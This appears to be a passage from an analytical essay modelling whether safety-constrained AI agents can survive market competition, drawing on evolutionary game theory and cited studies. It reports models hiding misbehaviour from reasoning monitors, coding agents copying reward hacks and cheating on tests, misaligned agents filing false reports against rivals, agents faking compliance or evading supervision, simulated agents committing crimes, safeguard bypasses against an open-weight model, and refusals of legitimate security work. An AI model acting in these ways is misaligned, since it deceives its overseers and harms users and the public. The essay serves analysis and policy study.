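Even if punishers wait for enough partners, they die out when they are rare and groups form at random, because they keep spending resources on signals and seldom find those partners. But if group members are slightly related, at a level based on human foraging groups, and cooperation returns four times what members put in, punishers can spread even when they start out rare, as long as each needs no more than three others to act. Groups that require only four punishers out of 18 get about two thirds of the gains available with higher requirements.

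In this model, second-order free-riders replace the members who neither cooperate nor punish, but punishers remain about as common as before. In a group with exactly enough punishers, one that stopped would end the punishment and lose its share of the benefits. The benefits it keeps by continuing in such groups make up for its wasted effort in others.

Relatedness helps only because it makes punishers meet one another more often than they would by chance. Companies could get the same effect by introducing a refusal policy on one trading platform where many participants already support it. They would still need a signal that is hard to fake, because an agent could announce that it refuses defectors, benefit from the protection, and then trade with them anyway. A deposit that the agent forfeits if it trades with defectors might work better.

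The option to stay out can also help cooperation get started. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) discusses a model in which some individuals ignore the joint project and work alone. When everyone else defects, these loners spread, and cooperators who punish can then become established among them. A business that keeps its agents off a marketplace full of cheats is in much the same position as the loners.

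Boyd and colleagues assume that an outnumbered defector can do little to its punishers. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) finds that coordinated punishment no longer spreads if defectors can punish cooperators. A small company that refuses to deal with a dominant AI developer could lose access to a model it needs.

### Rivals that slow each other down

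In the race game described earlier, an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but may lose everything in a disaster. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a safe developer that punishes rivals after seeing them cut corners. The punisher slows them down, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, but also loses some of its own speed.

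Suppose the final prize is large, punishers and unsafe developers are equally common, and punishment slows both sides by the same amount. Their formula then gives these thresholds:

| Speed each side loses | Punisher's speed | Unsafe rival's speed | Disaster risk above which punishers do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 1.125 | Stopped | 0.375 | 56% |
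| 1.5 | Stopped | Stopped | 33% |

In the last row, neither developer reaches the prize when a punisher meets an unsafe rival. Punishers still do better overall, because when they meet each other they work at full speed and share the prize safely. But safe developers that never punish can free-ride. When nobody cuts corners, they do exactly as well as punishers, so they can become common by chance, and unsafe developers can then spread among them.

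Punishment can go too far when it slows the rival much more than the punisher. A punisher that slows itself by 0.3 to slow its rival by 1 works at a speed of 0.7 against the rival's 0.5 and wins the race. Punishers can then take over even at risks below 33%, where developers as a group would earn more by working unsafely. Rewarding safe rivals avoids this side effect but usually does less to reduce unsafe work. Developers that give rewards also lose ground to safe developers that don't.

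*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that promise to be safe and then break the promise. Before each race, two developers can agree to work safely. If either declines, both can take risks without punishment. Developers willing to sign usually cut corners against rivals that refuse, so a rival doesn't gain an easy victory by staying out.

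In their simulations, developers that openly take risks dominate when the disaster risk is low. Developers that sign and punish violators dominate across much of the middle range of risk, where safety is better for the group but individual developers are tempted to cut corners. Nobody has to estimate the risk in advance to decide whom to punish. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. But if punishing slows the punisher as much as the violator, some developers sign and then cheat.

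As in the original race game, "better for the group" refers only to what developers earn. Even if harm to outsiders made safety worthwhile, developers could decline to promise it and go unpunished. Signers would then drop their precautions, much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allow them to loosen some commitments when rivals lack safeguards. Voluntary commitments are therefore a poor substitute for regulation when most of the harm falls on outsiders.

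### Penalties that are too small or too large

Punishers make mistakes about whom to punish. Lo and Zhao model a penalty π, the fraction of its growth that an agent loses when people judge it to be self-directed. People misjudge both compliant and self-directed agents 10% of the time. Compliance costs an agent 0.10 of its growth. An agent can instead pay 0.15 to appear compliant without being so, or 0.20 to spread through channels that nobody supervises, and it then avoids the penalty altogether. Relative to a self-directed agent that faces no penalty, the four types grow by

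compliant: 0.90 × (1 − 0.10π)

openly self-directed: 1 − 0.90π

appearing compliant: 0.85

avoiding supervision: 0.80

Compliant agents grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, the penalty is too small to offset the growth that agents lose by complying. At 0.10, for example, open self-direction gives 0.91 and compliance 0.891. Above the range, mistaken penalties slow compliant agents so much that agents faking compliance grow faster. A complete boycott, with a penalty of 1, would leave compliant agents at 0.81 and fakers at 0.85.

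The accuracy of the judgements matters more than the severity of the penalty:

| Error rate | Smallest penalty that works | Largest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | No upper limit |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 30% | None | None |

Making compliance harder to fake has a similar effect. With 10% errors, the upper limit disappears if faking costs 0.19 instead of 0.15. If faking costs no more than real compliance, no penalty works. This is a realistic worry because AI systems can learn to hide misconduct. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment that penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

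### Who does the checking

Judging agents accurately takes work, which people can leave to others. Suppose a market of well-behaved agents saves every company $5,000 a year, and checking which agents behave well costs a company $1,000. If the saving reaches everyone equally, a company that never checks gets the same $5,000 and keeps its $1,000. Checking is worthwhile only if more than a fifth of the saving goes exclusively to companies that check.

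Lo and Zhao show that accurate targeting always dies out in their model if its benefits are fully shared. If checkers get enough private benefit, targeting can survive, but only above a critical share of checkers. In the earlier repair example, the failure probability is 0.02 and the alignment cost is 0.10. If checkers are right 95% of the time and everyone else picks at random, selection favours no alignment at all until 79% of people check. Below that share, checking brings no return, so even fewer people check. This decline is most likely for constraints that protect strangers, because checking those brings a customer almost no private benefit.

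### Whether AI agents will punish each other

Agents might do the checking more cheaply than people, if they are willing to punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. Agents could keep their tokens or put them in a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Agents also chose between a group without sanctions and one where a member could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

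Agents running on Llama 3.3 joined the sanctioning group more than 99% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. Agents running on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini joined 28% of the time and contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of cases. In a comparable experiment, people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. These models are now old, but the results are a reason not to assume that more capable agents will volunteer to enforce rules.

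Punishment can also target the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested small open-weight models in a similar game and found that costly punishment did not increase cooperation. At some model sizes, agents punished generous contributors more than stingy ones.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes more encouraging experiments in which language-model agents evolved a norm of punishing those who fail to punish defectors. Such a norm would remove the advantage of second-order free-riders. But the experimenters chose the agents' goals and payoffs, which largely determined the outcome. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" has no such payoff for enforcing rules.

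### Whether punishment changes behaviour

A penalty can reduce a defector's share by shrinking its business, even if the defector doesn't change its behaviour. It is less clear that penalties deter AI agents from defecting. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town of Grok agents that could steal, attack each other and burn down buildings. When agents could report crimes from anywhere, a shared record of signed actions proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone. Crime was lower with the record in four out of five matched pairs of runs.

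In those runs, the worst offender kept committing crimes after being sanctioned. It committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them. Blocking crimes before they took effect worked every time. Other groups should repeat the test with different models, because the researchers had prompted the main offender to behave badly and two of them designed the record-keeping protocol.

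Defection can also spread by imitation faster than punishment removes it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only a cheat could pass, and told them not to cheat. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw in the team's record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

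Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of them in the record also cheated. In another comparison, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. Penalising the agents themselves might deter them more, but the record also showed them code that passed the test, which was useful whether or not anyone approved of it.

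If six agents see a rejected cheat and 34% of them copy it, one cheat leads to about two more, so removing the first cheater does not stop the spread. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When the record showed a cheat but did not show whether the system had accepted it, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a similar experiment where the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

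Most of Vaid's experiments used one OpenAI model, and all of them involved programming. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. An agent that does this would need much less policing, so differences in training may matter more than the design of the penalty.

### When defectors use the punishment system

Agents can also use a reporting system against their competitors. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated marketing on social media, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. In the simplest version, a single report removed an agent. Half of the agents were misaligned. In one set of tests, the researchers had made them misaligned by training them on bad medical advice and insecure code. This training had nothing to do with reporting, but the agents still filed false reports against rivals. In the marketing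 and chatbot settings, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

In Lo and Zhao's terms, targeting there was little better than chance, so a heavier penalty would not have helped. The same misaligned agents made mostly accurate reports in the fishery, because overfishing left fewer fish for them too. This is another reason to expect peers to police the harms they suffer themselves. The best alternative system kept a reliability score for each agent and lowered it by more with each repeated false report. It removed about half as many good agents while removing the same number of bad ones.

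Whoever runs the system can also abuse it. In another study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town and cheated. The host let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The other agents kept reporting and did not try to remove the host's agents. When every organisation could verify the record for itself, the same tricks produced no crimes or false convictions in ten runs.

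The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a powerful participant can also punish a developer for keeping a constraint. Payment companies and cloud providers could enforce rules without waiting for thousands of small customers to coordinate, but they could use the same power just as effectively against agents they dislike for other reasons.

### What a working scheme would need

Participants have to know whom they are dealing with. If a boycott reduces an agent's growth by 10% but returning under a new name reduces it by only 1%, the real penalty is 1%, which is too small to offset a 5% gain from defecting. New identities must therefore be hard to obtain, or newcomers must earn trust before they get full access. *CoopEval* (2026) includes a suitable test of reputation, in which agents meet new partners in every round and see those partners' past interactions.

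Participants also need records that they can check for themselves. Suppose an agent gains 0.05 in growth by defecting and would lose 0.15 if every partner caught and refused it. If partners can prove 42% of violations, constrained agents need a share of 79% before refusals offset the gain (0.05 ÷ (0.42 × 0.15)). If they can prove 92%, the share needed falls to 36%. The proof rates come from the simulated town, and the calculation ignores false accusations and what partners lose by refusing, so the true thresholds would be higher. Vaid's results also suggest that the record should identify cheaters but leave out the methods that worked, though nobody has tested this precaution.

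To reach the necessary share, a group of companies could copy Boyd and colleagues' punishers by signing a pledge to refuse defectors that takes effect only once the signatories account for, say, 70% of the market. Until then, signatories would give up almost nothing. The threshold would need to allow for departures, because a pledge that starts just above the tipping point could fail when one large company leaves. Competition law may also forbid rivals to organise a boycott, so the companies might need a regulator's approval.

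## Whether constrained and unconstrained agents can share the market

Constrained agents can survive a failed boycott if unconstrained agents mostly serve different customers. A hospital and a maker of erotic chatbots want different things from an agent, so neither type has to win the whole market. But the conditions biologists have found for two competing types to coexist are stricter than this example suggests.

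### Competing for one resource or two

*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states that "complete competitors cannot coexist." If two species live on the same limited resource, the one with even a slight lasting advantage eventually replaces the other. The odds rule gives the same result for agents when s is constant.

In 1953 the geneticist Howard Levene described how two types can persist when each does better in a different habitat. CSHL Press' *Balancing Selection in a Heterogeneous Environment* explains his model with an insect that lays half its eggs on each of two plants, A and B. Suppose that type a survives twice as well as type b on plant A, but only a third as well on plant B, and that each plant feeds a fixed number of adults. When type a is rare, nearly all its competitors are type b, so its numbers change each generation by a factor of

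½ × 2 + ½ × ⅓ = 1.17

When type b is rare, its factor is ½ × ½ + ½ × 3 = 1.75. Both types grow when rare, so neither disappears.

The types can coexist only if each plant has its own limit on how many adults it produces. Without these limits, the type with the higher average survival would always win. A rare type can persist under them because most of its rivals on the plant that suits it survive less well there, and they cannot take its places by doing well on the other plant.

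### Two markets for agents

Suppose 70% of the demand for agents comes from a regulated market, where constrained agents do 10% better than unconstrained ones. The other 30% comes from a permissive market, where constrained agents do 30% worse. Whether both kinds can share the market depends on where each market gets its next generation of agents.

If each market copies only the agents that succeeded there, constrained agents take over the regulated market and lose the permissive one. They end up as 70% of all deployed agents.

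Levene's model assumes more mixing. Each market still has a fixed amount of work, but developers build the next generation from the agents in use across both markets and offer the same mix in each. The growth factors are then

rare constrained agents: 0.7 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.98

rare unconstrained agents: 0.7 ÷ 1.10 + 0.3 ÷ 0.70 = 1.065

Constrained agents therefore disappear, although they are the better choice for most of the work. Both types persist only if the regulated market accounts for between 75% and 82.5% of demand.

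If the markets merge completely, both types share a single limit. For example, both might depend on the same scarce computing chips, which go to whichever type sells best overall. Constrained agents then grow by an average factor of 0.98 relative to unconstrained ones (s = 0.02) and fall from 90% of the market to 50% in about 109 generations. Both types persist only if demand is divided at exactly 75%, where they tie.

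| Regulated share of demand | Each market copies its own agents | Separate demand, shared supply | Merged markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% constrained | Constrained agents disappear | Constrained agents disappear |
| 80% | 80% constrained | Both persist, 67% constrained | Unconstrained agents disappear |
| 90% | 90% constrained | Unconstrained agents disappear | Unconstrained agents disappear |

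Small differences make coexistence under shared supply even less likely. Maynard Smith and Hoekstra (1980), in *Polymorphism in a varied environment*, considered a type with a 10% advantage in one habitat and a 10% disadvantage in the other. Both types persist only if the first habitat produces between 50% and 55% of the population. With differences of 1%, the range shrinks to 50% to 50.5%. If the alignment tax is only a few per cent, constrained and unconstrained agents could coexist this way only if the division of demand happened to fall within a similarly narrow range.

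Sorting makes coexistence much easier. Suppose developers offer three quarters of each type in the market that suits it and one quarter in the other. A rare type's ratio to its rivals is then three times its overall ratio in the better market and a third of it in the worse one. With 70% of demand in the regulated market, rare constrained agents grow by a factor of 2.38 (0.7 × 3 × 1.10 + 0.3 × ⅓ × 0.70), and rare unconstrained agents by 1.50. Both types can persist even if only 52% of each goes to its better market. Some sorting seems likely, since AI companies have sales departments to match agents to customers.

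A more flexible agent could still replace both constrained and unconstrained agents. In *Long-term adaptive diversity in Levene-type models*, Kisdi (2001) showed that an intermediate type can take over if it does nearly as well as the specialist in each habitat, but that the population can split into two specialists if the intermediate does poorly in both. Suppose a developer can switch safeguards on or off for each customer, and the resulting agent does 8% better than an unconstrained one in the regulated market and 5% worse in the permissive one. It grows by a factor of 1.04 when it is rare among unconstrained agents and 1.09 when it is rare among constrained ones, and once it is common, neither specialist can return.

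OpenAI and Anthropic already adjust safeguards in this way through their programmes for verified security researchers. If such arrangements spread, one lineage could include both constrained and unconstrained agents, and a count of lineages would not show the division.

### Mixtures that correct themselves

Customers don't have to fall into two separate markets for a mixture to be stable. Constrained agents may first win the customers who value their limits most, and then have to persuade people who care less. Their advantage shrinks as they spread:

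advantage = a − bx

where x is their share. The advantage is zero at x = a ÷ b. With a = 0.06 and b = 0.08, the balance is at 75%. Constrained agents have an advantage of 0.02 at a share of 50% and a disadvantage of 0.012 at 90%, so the share moves back towards 75% from either side. Where a tipping point exists, by contrast, the share moves further away from it.

A higher alignment tax then lowers the share of constrained agents but doesn't necessarily eliminate them. If the tax reduces their advantage by 0.02 at every share, their equilibrium share falls from 75% to 50%. The drop is smaller if customers differ more. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.20, the equilibrium share also starts at 75%, but the same tax lowers it only to 65%. Constrained agents disappear only if a falls to zero or below, when even their keenest customers no longer prefer them.

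The market may take a long time to reach equilibrium. With a = 0.06 and b = 0.08, a small gap between the constrained agents' share and its equilibrium value halves in about 46 generations, or 23 years at six months per generation. A slow decline in their share could therefore end in either a stable mixture or extinction, and the two would look the same for years. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether s shrinks as constrained agents become rarer.

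### How refusals leave room for weaker models

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, looked for this kind of sorting in votes on LMArena, the comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. They estimated a model of whether users write a safe or a risky prompt and which answer they prefer when either language model might refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts.

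Suppose 80% of prompts are ordinary and 20% are risky, and that proprietary models win 80% of the ordinary prompts but, because of refusals, only 40% of the risky ones. They would then win 72% overall. If every model followed the same refusal policy, proprietary models might win 80% of both kinds. Kireyev and Vitorino likewise find that uniform moderation rules could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models. A regulator that wants both safety and competition may therefore have to trade some of one for the other.

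This finding supports coexistence, but LMArena users vote without paying for a better answer, so these market shares are not shares of sales. A uniform rule would also not bind people who modify a model on their own computers. They might be the only source of answers that everyone else refuses to give, which would leave a small unconstrained market instead of none.

Customers may also differ more in other tastes than in their tolerance for refusals. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, also used LMArena votes and found that tastes varied mainly over style, such as length, tone and formatting, which a developer can change without altering any safeguards.

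Purchases also suggest a divided market, though not necessarily one divided over safety. OpenRouter gives programmers access to many companies' models through one interface, so switching is easy. In a student thesis, Lisk (2026) used six months of its data and estimated that buyers switched much more readily among open models, or among proprietary ones, than between the two groups. This would be strong evidence for separate markets if refusals were the main reason, but price, privacy and habit could produce the same pattern.

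Price is a plausible reason because the difference is so large. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence, and that no single model dominated every kind of use. It also estimated that a 1% price increase reduces use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. At that rate, a safeguard that raised the price by 0.8%, the rough estimate for Anthropic's newer filters, would reduce use of a developer's models by only about 1%.

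### Where the market already divides

The division over safeguards is clearest in security work. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, is available to anyone. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models.

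Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but tests of the previous version, GLM-5.2, are consistent with their findings. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the non-profit SaferAI found the model refused none of the group's tasks on hacking or potentially dangerous biology. Defenders also use these models, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, so both attackers and defenders want fewer refusals.

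Defence buyers can be permissive about one constraint and strict about another. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude but also feared that Anthropic might alter the model after selling it. Some customers of companion chatbots want sexual content, while parents, courts and state attorneys general press for age checks. A bank may insist on records of everything its agent does but have no preference about whether it will write sexual content.

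The two-market example therefore has to be applied to each constraint separately. Audit logs could become universal in business while limits on military use disappear from defence contracts, and a single figure for the share of constrained agents would not show either change.

Open-weight models with their refusals removed could serve the permissive side of any of these markets. Download counts are a poor measure of how much people use these models, because one copy can carry out a million tasks and a hobbyist may download ten versions without using any. The counts also miss companies that remove the refusals from a model they already have.

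The number of agents that people could modify may grow for reasons unrelated to refusals. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that open models will win a larger share of repetitive automation. Sorting invoices rarely gives a model reason to refuse, so its owner gains little by removing its safeguards.

### What users give up for an open-weight model

Someone who wants an agent without refusals usually has to accept a less capable open-weight model. Researchers measure this gap in capability as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted only publicly available models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable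 5.2, scored 368.

| What the lag measures | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

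The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the average general lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 171 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of those scores come from only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap had narrowed from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months.

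Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A single release can also narrow the gap. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that when the model appeared in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison noted that no earlier open-weight model had scored so high relative to the frontier. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

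The lag matters mainly to customers whose tasks are near the limit of what any model can do. For easier work, buyers who choose open-weight models give up very little and save money. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Actual costs may differ, because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

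For those customers, the choice depends on how often the better model refuses. Suppose a closed model completes 90% of the tasks it accepts, while an open-weight model completes 80% and refuses none. The closed model is better for customers if it refuses less than about 11% of their requests, since 0.90 × 0.89 is about 0.80. Most customers are refused far less often than that, but in Campbell and colleagues' data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests from students defending computer systems. If the open-weight model improves to 88%, the threshold falls to about 2%, and many more customers would do better with the open-weight model.

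The lag in open-weight models therefore helps keep the permissive market small, but safety constraints do not cause the lag. Open-weight models trail because the leading developers do not release the weights of their best models. If one of those developers sold an equally capable model without refusals, its customers would not have to accept a weaker model to avoid refusals. The lag protects constrained agents only while all the leading closed developers keep their constraints.

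A steady lag also does not compound, because a customer who is always four months behind has the same handicap in every generation, as does a seller whose product always costs 5% more. Unconstrained agents would keep falling further behind only if the lag kept growing or if they had less money to reinvest.

### How much separation protects anyone

Profit from one market can pay for entry into another. Suppose an unconstrained developer has $300 million of sales in the permissive market and keeps 40%, or $120 million, as profit. It could make up for its disadvantage with regulated customers by offering them a 10% discount, which would cost only $7 million on $70 million of sales. This works if customers merely prefer constraints, but if the law requires them, the developer has to add them before it can sell.

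Constrained developers can use the same strategy. Suppose the regulated market has $700 million of sales, the unregulated market has $300 million, and developers in both spend a fifth of their sales on research. Constrained developers then spend $140 million and unconstrained developers $60 million. Constrained agents might become so much more capable that permissive customers choose them despite their refusals. Using money from one market to compete in the other therefore favours whichever type of developer has the larger market, at least until the other type catches up by copying.

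Agents can also move between markets, for example when an employee connects a downloaded model to a company's systems without permission. Suppose the permissive market contains only unconstrained agents, and in each generation they replace 1% of the agents in the regulated market, where constrained agents still do 10% better. Selection removes the newcomers slowly, so the unconstrained share of the regulated market settles at 11%. If 5% are replaced each generation, it settles at 55%, and above about 9%, constrained agents disappear from the regulated market too.

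AISI points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor every user, ban the dangerous ones or withdraw the model. A company that releases the weights of a constrained model for regulated customers may therefore supply the permissive market as well.

Separation lets both types of agent survive, but it also sends the most dangerous customers to the agents with the fewest limits. If 1,000 of a million customers want help with a crime, they will look for an agent that doesn't refuse, and they can find one whether unconstrained agents have 30% of the market or 1%. Even a small unconstrained market would therefore still endanger the public, however complete the separation.

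Attackers may not need much money. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on Firefox users for about $1,000 of computing. Firefox has about 200 million users, so a model could enable widespread harm even with a small share of the market. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But many disclosures come from people trying to fix software, so the wave alone doesn't show how much damage attackers did with unconstrained models.

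Separation gives defenders some time. If open-weight models gain a dangerous ability four to seven months after closed ones, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. They could do this with Mythos Preview from April 2026, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 followed in August. The delay helps more when people install fixes quickly, since a published fix can show attackers where to look.
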